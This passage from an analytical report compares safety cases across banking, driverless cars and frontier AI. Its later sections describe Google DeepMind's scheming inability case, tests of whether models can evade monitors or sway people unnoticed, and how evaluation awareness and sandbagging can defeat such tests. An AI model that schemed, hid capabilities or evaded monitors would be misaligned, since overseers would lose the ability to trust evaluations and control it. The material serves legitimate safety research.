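The floor was in effect in about 80 per cent of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025 (Basel Committee, 2025). The European Union began phasing it in in January 2025. Britain has postponed its version of the reforms until 1 January 2027, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. American regulators proposed a new package of capital rules on 19 March 2026 and had not finalised it that spring, according to a law firm's post on a Columbia Law School blog.

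The rules for trading have changed too, though only about 40 per cent of jurisdictions have the new version in force, according to the Bank for International Settlements. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a trading desk with more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99 per cent level to switch to the standard approach. Banks must also leave fees and commissions out of the results they test, since steady fee income can hide a trading loss.

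### Losses too rare to backtest

A year of trading is long enough to distinguish a loss that happens once in 100 days from one that happens once in 20, but it is much less useful for checking a loss that a model predicts once in 1,000 days. Such a loss would be absent from 78 per cent of years if the model were correct, and from 37 per cent even if the loss were four times as frequent as predicted.

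Counting breaches also ignores their size. Two banks with a VaR of $10 million may each have three breaches a year and be in the green zone, even if one loses $11 million each time and the other loses $500 million. The new trading rules address part of this problem by basing capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but the backtest still counts VaR breaches, so supervisors test a different number from the one that determines capital.

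For loans, the default rate is only an input to the Basel formula, which calculates the capital a bank needs to cover its losses in a year so bad that it should occur once in 1,000 years. Those losses depend on how many borrowers default together. By the rule used earlier for gas tanks, confirming the once-in-1,000-years frequency at 95 per cent confidence would take 3,000 years of bank records without such a loss. Pooling records from many banks would help less than it does with tanks, because the same recession hits all the banks.

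An AI developer could backtest a forecast of how often its safeguards fail to block harmful requests, if someone detects the failures. But Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case sets a limit of one in ten million a year, which is too low for any backtest to check. The German banks underestimated defaults even though their supervisors could eventually count them, so there is little reason to expect less bias in an estimate that nobody can backtest.

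## Driverless cars: a safety case checked against crash records

Driverless taxis now cover millions of miles a week in American cities, and their operators must report crashes to a federal regulator. Researchers can therefore compare a company's safety argument with what happened afterwards, which nobody can yet do to the same extent for frontier AI models. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

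### Absence of unreasonable risk

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives the top claim of Waymo's safety case as the "absence of unreasonable risk" in its taxi service. The phrase comes from car-industry standards, which define a risk as unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in its context. This is a claim about harm, so it passes the test that Buhl and colleagues set for safety cases. But it contains no number, so someone still has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

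UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires a complete argument covering a long list of hazards, but sets no maximum crash rate. As Favarò and colleagues quote it, "acceptable" means "sufficient to achieve the overall item risk as determined in the safety case". A reviewer can use the standard to find a hazard the developer forgot, but two companies with very different crash rates could both conform to it.

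Waymo sorts hazards into three groups. An example from each is a badly placed sensor that leaves a blind spot, a car that drives too close to a cyclist, and a stranger who gets into an empty taxi. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software. For one, engineers predict crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compare the prediction with a rate for human drivers. They base the prediction on crashes and near misses from earlier driving, and simulate how the near misses might have ended. For another, they test how the software reacts when other road users cause a conflict, and compare its reactions with a model of a sober, attentive driver.

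Other criteria concern process, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and resolved serious problems on time. The safety case is therefore partly a risk estimate and partly a check that Waymo followed its own procedures. Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets, and they say nobody can yet combine the different risks into a single figure. An internal Safety Board weighs the twelve results and decides whether to approve a release. It can also limit the release to certain cities or cap the miles the fleet may drive.

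To guard against confirmation bias, Waymo has people who did not develop its safety methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks their work. But all of them work within Waymo's process, and in 2021 the company proposed that manufacturers should certify their own safety cases. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show a car is ready. An outsider who cannot see the targets or the predictions has to rely largely on the crash record.

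### The distance needed for a clean record

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the formula for failure-free testing to road deaths. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

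Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Safety Impact*, the company's regularly updated web page. That is almost the RAND distance, but the record is not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit cars waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate includes crashes like this, so a fair comparison has to count it. Less serious crashes involving Waymo's fleet have been numerous enough for researchers to compare its crash rates directly with those of human drivers, without needing a clean record.

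### Fifty million miles, counted by outsiders

The newest independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 and had not been peer reviewed when IIHS released it in July. Operators then had to report even a scrape from a parking-lot kerb, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the operators' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident.

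They started with 1,692 reports from Waymo, Cruise and other companies. After they removed duplicates, incidents on private property and cases where a person was driving, 736 crashes remained, and they judged that 159 of them were, or possibly were, serious enough to report. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The figures for human drivers cover 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, and both sets of figures exclude motorways.

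| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Struck from behind by one other vehicle | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
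| Cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. The comparison is much less certain for rarer outcomes. Waymo had only one pedestrian crash, so its true rate could be anywhere from 97 per cent below the human rate to 69 per cent above it. The absence of deaths is also weak evidence, because human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about one time in three.

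Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles, which settles some of these questions. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists where they would have had 65. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95 per cent figure implies about 3 crashes instead of 58, and with so few crashes the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent.

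Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it does not publish a separate comparison for them. Its cars have also had too few head-on crashes in which an airbag went off to show a clear difference from human drivers.

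### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo's employees wrote many of the studies that favour it, including the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks. Firms that supply their own risk estimates can make them too low, as banks did with their capital models. But Waymo has less freedom to do this than a bank, because federal rules require it to report its crashes, and it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

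The IIHS researchers judged each crash themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo would have had to report three times its actual mileage to produce a 68 per cent reduction where none existed. Insurance claims are another check, although the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the analysis. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

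The choice of human benchmark is harder to settle. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the police figures to allow for them. Without that correction, its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, while the IIHS study uses averages for whole urban areas. In San Francisco, Waymo's human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS rate is 1.27. The reduction for the city is 90 per cent using Waymo's figures and 76 per cent using the IIHS figures, so both methods show a benefit but differ on its size.

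Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than this average does not make a car "safe", and that a careful driver might do much better than average. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a reasonable answer for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend would need a different comparison.

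A robotaxi can also drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody on board. This explains part of the difference in injuries, but probably not most of it, because airbags inflate even in an empty Waymo, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82 per cent.

Roads and weather limit how far the results apply. The comparisons leave out motorways, and none of Waymo's cities in the data has much snow, so a low crash rate in Phoenix is limited evidence about a first winter in a colder city. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the human mileage data do not record it. In the IIHS sample, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so the taxis do not appear to have avoided night driving.

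Software updates create a more basic problem, because the testing formula is valid only if the program stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that researchers commonly do the same for technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Recent driving also makes up most of the total. The fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, a new release running on the whole fleet would need less than four weeks, or about 14 million miles, without a serious-injury crash to show that it was better than human drivers on that measure. For fatal crashes it would need about eight months, or 136 million miles, and Waymo may well have changed the software again by then.

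The pooled record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo approves releases than about the release now on the road. A process that regularly approved dangerous software would eventually produce a worse record, but the current record does not rule out one bad update.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash, but here it added to her injuries. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

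California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this. State rules at the time required a company to certify that its cars were safe but not to submit a safety case. The DMV therefore had no safety case in which to check whether Cruise had considered that someone might be under the car when it pulled over.

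It is also hard to say how dangerous Cruise's cars were overall. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, and judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 9. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish the necessary mileage. Federal rules still do not require companies to report mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

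Even a complete crash record would miss some failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped for children. Compliance with traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria, but these incidents do not appear in Waymo's crash rate because they injured nobody. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

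### What regulators now require

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and use a safety case to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel set of rules under which manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. The draft of those rules set no single performance limit, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, so the UN texts require a safety case without setting a maximum acceptable number of crashes.

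The European Union and Britain can both apply the new regulation as members of the UN agreement, and they also have their own laws. A 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. It gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate.

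Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles for self-driving vehicles to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This benchmark is stricter than the average driver used in the American studies, but harder to measure. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Its code of practice for trials already asks companies to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version.

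California finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Applicants must now submit a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's readiness to operate it, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains. They must also complete at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for cars, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study. The required mileage can expose a very bad system, but most of the evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver has to come from the safety case.

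The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must supply mileage data and more detailed collision reports, so the state should be able to calculate the crash rate for Waymo's competitors, which nobody could do for Cruise.

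## Google DeepMind's scheming case: arguing that a model is not capable enough

Waymo's crashes are common enough to count, but developers need to rule out some AI harms before they happen even once. One is severe damage from scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's models were not capable of causing such damage.

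Google DeepMind's scheming case is an inability argument. The developer names a harm, works out which capabilities a model would need to cause it, and tests the model on tasks that require them. If the model fails, the developer infers that it can't cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues used the same kind of argument in their sample safety case. Inability arguments are attractive because the developer doesn't have to show that the model has good aims or that the safeguards around it work.

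### From an untestable claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. The main claim to be supported is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. No test can check that directly, so the template replaces it step by step with narrower claims, and each replacement depends on an assumption.

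| Claim | Assumption behind the next, narrower claim |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable risk of familiar kinds of attack | The developer has found the attacks that matter most |
| It can't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice in attacking vital infrastructure | The test tasks call for the skills a real attacker needs |
| It can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's score on the test tasks | The testers brought out the model's full ability |
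| It did not do so in the tests | – |

To make the claim testable, the developer replaces attacks on power stations with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. These exercises are proxies, or stand-ins, for a real attack. Suppose apprentices solve 12 of 30 exercises, and non-experts with the model's help solve 7. This is good evidence about performance on the exercises, but it is evidence about power stations only if people who do badly at the exercises would also do badly at a real attack. The waterworks similarly had to infer the risk to the town from compliance with BS5500.

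Goemans and colleagues want experiments or expert judgement to support this step, and they warn that commercial pressure could tempt testers to pick tasks the model is bad at. A low score may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Models can do much better with a web browser, better instructions or extra training on similar tasks, so testers should keep adding such help until scores stop improving. Engineers can often work out what a pump will do from its design, but nobody can do this for a large neural network. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the evidence has to come from observing what the model does.

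The developer doesn't test every attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, but a model may do very well on an expert's task and still do badly on a beginner's.

Nobody can write a proxy test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its claim of "no risk" from these attacks with evidence alone, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. That argument would be hard to supply, because monitoring detects an attack only after it has begun, so it can limit the damage but can't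 reduce the risk to zero.

Goemans and colleagues chose not to put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought that tying test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a precision that nobody yet has. This is honest, but it means that even a completely successful case of this type gives no estimate of the remaining risk.

### DeepMind's two premises

DeepMind applied the same approach to scheming. Its top claim was that a given model, in a given setting, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, which means that it had aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two premises:

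- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of them.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developer has deployed it, and its ability to use that knowledge.

DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

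The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests checked whether a model could conceal what it had done, get past an automated monitor or influence a person's decision unnoticed. Most of the awareness tests checked whether a model would identify and change a setting on its computer that was blocking its task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's most capable models, did poorly on the most demanding tests of concealment and did not reliably show the awareness measured by the other tests. DeepMind concluded that its models were "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. However, in one test, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without detection. DeepMind also called some of its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary" and cautioned against relying heavily on the human scores,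 which came from very few people.

### What the reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter confirmation bias among those who wrote the case. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had much less contact with the developer than METR, a research organisation, had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

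The review used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of its co-authors, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby and set out in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. An analyst first checks that the top claim must be true if every supporting claim is true. The analyst then weighs each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Finally, the analyst searches for defeaters, and the developer has to either resolve each one or assess and openly accept the risk it leaves.

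Some of the most serious problems concerned scope. The published case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software in a working system. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not say whether this meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as research.

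The top claim was also broader than the argument for it. It ruled out severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model, while the argument dealt only with harm through scheming.

The reviewers then looked for cases where severe harm had not needed stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after it installed faulty code. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, and both firms had ordinary oversight.

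These examples refute the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, although Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because both were accidents. A model trying to cause such a failure would still have to get its change past the people checking it. But the examples show that a single change can be enough, and that the people checking sometimes miss it even when nobody is trying to deceive them. That makes it doubtful that a model would need the stealth of a top human.

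Errors of this kind matter more than the number of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check its software properly against the safety requirements. Software-related accidents happened because the requirements were wrong, as they were for MCAS. Similarly, a perfect test of stealth would not protect against a harm that doesn't require stealth.

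The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the stealth and awareness it would need to scheme in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, so the eleven results amounted to about three. Of the five stealth tests, two supported DeepMind's conclusion, two were weak evidence against it, and poor performance on the last could have reflected poor planning. The reviewers added that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet failure rates of around one in a billion, and that testing alone can't establish rates that low, as is the case with airliner software.

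The review is harsh in some ways. The reviewers applied the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, but DeepMind may have been publishing research. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters they listed. The reviewers praised the company for setting out its argument and releasing its tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Bloomfield helped create the review's method, so the review is not independent evidence that the method is good, but most of its objections make sense without the method.

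DeepMind had not estimated the risk from the ten defeaters it knew about, or explained why that risk was acceptable. The company clarified its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The main text of the review reports no reply to the criticisms.

### Models that recognise a test

Both the cyber template and DeepMind's case assume that a model which fails a test could not have passed it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, could make that assumption false. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use, or fail on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

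A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model without the capability always fails the test, and a model with it fails by accident 5 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops to about 0.6 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.006

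If there is an even chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose, the probability that it fails rises from 5 to 52.5 per cent. A failed test then leaves a 5.5 per cent chance that the model has the capability. Running ten tests instead of one would lower this only to 5.3 per cent, because a model that was hiding its ability would fail all ten.

The problem of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is worst for tests of situational awareness. A model needs some situational awareness to fail a test deliberately, so a poor score could mean that it has very little or that it has enough to hide it. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible but, according to Barrett and colleagues, gave no argument for ruling it out.

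Goemans and colleagues describe one countermeasure: training the model on examples of the task done well. If the model has the ability, this training should usually bring it out, even if the model had been hiding it. The method can fail if the examples don't suit the model or if what it learns doesn't carry over to new tasks. Developers can also compare scores across successive models. A model would probably have to become somewhat aware before it could hide its awareness well, so scores should start to rise before they become misleading. This comparison works only if the capability grows gradually and the developer tests often enough to notice the rise.

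DeepMind's case doesn't cover models released in 2026. The company expected it to hold only for the immediate successors of the models it had tested, within four months. DeepMind could run the same tests again, but a later model's training data may include descriptions of them, which would make them easier for the model to recognise. The reviewers also point out that planning, creativity and an understanding of what people believe make a model more useful as well as stealthier. Developers are therefore working to improve abilities that the safety case depends on models lacking.

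### Adding up the doubts

Even a logically valid argument leaves some doubt about each claim, and small doubts add up quickly. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

If the claims are not independent, the chance could be higher or lower. The ten doubts of 5 per cent add up to 50 per cent, and the chance that at least one claim is false can't be more than that, however the claims are related, so the reviewer is guaranteed only 50 per cent confidence in the whole case. If the claims could only be false all together, that confidence could be as high as 95 per cent.

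Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both calculations to the part of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks. They imagined a developer who promises to detect such an attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and take the model offline within one more. They gave these claims illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 43 per cent. Including four assumptions that link the claims and their evidence lowered this to about 20 per cent. The doubts about all seven components added up to more than 100 per cent, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero. To be 95 per cent confident in this one small part of the safety case, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component.

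Those figures are low partly because of the method. The three claims are not really independent, since the same team and budget may be behind all of them. A developer who spells out every step of an argument also gets a lower score than one who leaves steps out, because each new claim adds some doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets an analyst compensate by adjusting the result by hand, but the result then depends on the analyst's judgement again.

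The individual probabilities are another weakness. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate these probabilities so that others could repeat the exercise, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. In 2017 two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, showed that proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments could produce implausible results. Counting the defeaters that a developer has resolved avoids multiplying probabilities, but resolving eight out of ten doesn't mean 80 per cent confidence. As *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes, the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

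DeepMind's argument has an advantage in such a calculation because the model has to lack only one of the two capabilities. If a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that it lacks stealth and 80 per cent confident that it lacks situational awareness, and the doubts are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96 per cent. But a model that recognised the tests could fail both sets on purpose, so the figure may be little higher than 80 per cent. The reviewer also has to believe that severe harm requires both capabilities. If the reviewer is 70 per cent confident of that, independently of the rest, confidence in the whole argument is between 56 and 67 per cent.

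### Why confidence is not a risk figure

A reviewer who wants to turn confidence in a safety case into an estimate of risk also needs to know how likely harm is if the argument is wrong. Being 60 per cent confident in the case does not imply a 40 per cent chance of disaster, because the model may be harmless even if the argument is poor.

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, and a reviewer is 90 per cent confident that the argument is right. If it is wrong, the reviewer thinks the chance is one in 100. The overall risk is:

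0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

That is one in 1,000, a thousand times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Better evidence showing that the risk is one in a billion if the argument is right would barely change the total. Raising confidence in the argument from 90 to 99 per cent would cut the total to about one in 10,000.

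The result also depends heavily on the one-in-100 figure. If the risk with a faulty argument were only one in 100,000, perhaps because other safeguards would catch the model, the total would be about two in a million. The overall risks in the two examples differ by a factor of about 500, even though the reviewer is 90 per cent confident in both. An inability argument doesn't provide an estimate of the risk if it is faulty, because it addresses whether a model has certain capabilities, not what a model with them would do. Someone would have to estimate separately how often such a model would try to cause harm, how often other safeguards would stop it and how bad the damage would be.

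## Models that put numbers on AI misuse

Google DeepMind's safety case did not estimate how often harm occurs or how bad it is. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate both for cybercrime. Its risk models start with an AI system's scores on hacking tests and produce an expected loss in dollars a year. Cybercrime is a sensible place to begin because, unlike scheming, it happens every day and there is some data on it. Developers need to model risks to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but experts have not agreed on how to model them.

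### Whether a safety case can do the same job

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, think a safety case can persuade its readers while leaving out a path to harm that lies outside its argument. Someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that would credibly support the top claim, whereas a risk modeller starts from the causes of harm and tries to follow the paths from each cause to its consequences.

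The reviewers of DeepMind's case found such a path. The argument about stealth did not cover accidents like the CrowdStrike update. An event tree that began with "the model changes widely used software" would have included a branch for such accidents, but only if someone had thought of that starting point.

Touzet and colleagues also object to replacing an untestable claim with a testable one, as the cyber template does with its practice exercises. Scores on the exercises don't show the steps by which a real attack would cause damage.

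A safety case's main claim can include a number, as it did in Buhl and colleagues' sample case. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed giving each claim in a safety case a probability and combining the probabilities into an overall level of confidence. Another proposed safety case combines evidence about attackers with evidence about a developer's safeguards to estimate the overall risk. Touzet and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that safety cases do not aim to estimate likelihood and severity, since a safety case can do so even though many don't.

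A number in the top claim still needs support, and most of that support will look like a risk model. This suggests using the risk model as evidence inside the safety case, a compromise that Touzet and colleagues accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, recommends the same arrangement. For the chlorine tank, the failure rates, wind directions and distances to the houses would form the risk model. The safety case would add the reasons for believing that those figures apply to this tank and that someone maintains the relief valve.

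Risk models share some of the weaknesses that Touzet and colleagues find in safety cases. A modeller can also miss a path to harm, and a long chain of uncertain steps produces an uncertain result in both. Touzet and colleagues concede that risk models have this second weakness, but argue that a model can still be useful when its result is a wide range. A safety case has to support a verdict, so the same uncertainty may make it useless.

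### From a test score to a yearly loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine cyber risk models, each covering one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable state hackers. The models use a general method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues hope to extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

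One model covers ransomware attacks on small firms. In it, a fairly skilled gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the firm's files and encrypts the originals. The gang then demands money to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. The expected yearly loss is the product of four factors. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
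|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $47.5 million | 2.4 |

The third factor is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step of an attack. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 aims, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. If a gang gets in 20 per cent of the time, then runs its program 50 per cent of the time, spreads through the network 40 per cent of the time and encrypts the files 50 per cent of the time, its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 per cent. If AI raises the first two figures to 25 and 60 per cent, the chance of success rises to 3 per cent. As with the reactor's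 pumps, each probability must be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened.

For the column without AI, the researchers combined police reports, figures from security companies and press coverage, and had one specialist review each model. The data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

The researchers used two sets of test tasks for the column with AI. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. When they ran their simulations in October 2025, the best published scores were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. They also modelled a hypothetical AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks. Neither set tests whether a system can trick an employee, although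 several of the nine attacks depend on that.

A Bayesian network connects the scores to the four factors. It is a diagram in which each box holds an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one box to another means that the second depends on the first. Arrows run from the test scores to factors such as the number of gangs and the chance of each step, so entering a higher score changes the whole calculation.

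Such networks can quickly become too large to fill in. A yes-or-no event that depends on three other yes-or-no events needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and an event that depends on ten needs 1,024. Murray and colleagues keep theirs small by making each step depend only on the test score and the step before it. They also treat each step as a complete success or a complete failure, although a real intruder may get in and leave traces that help the defenders later.

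### Nine experts and five simulated ones

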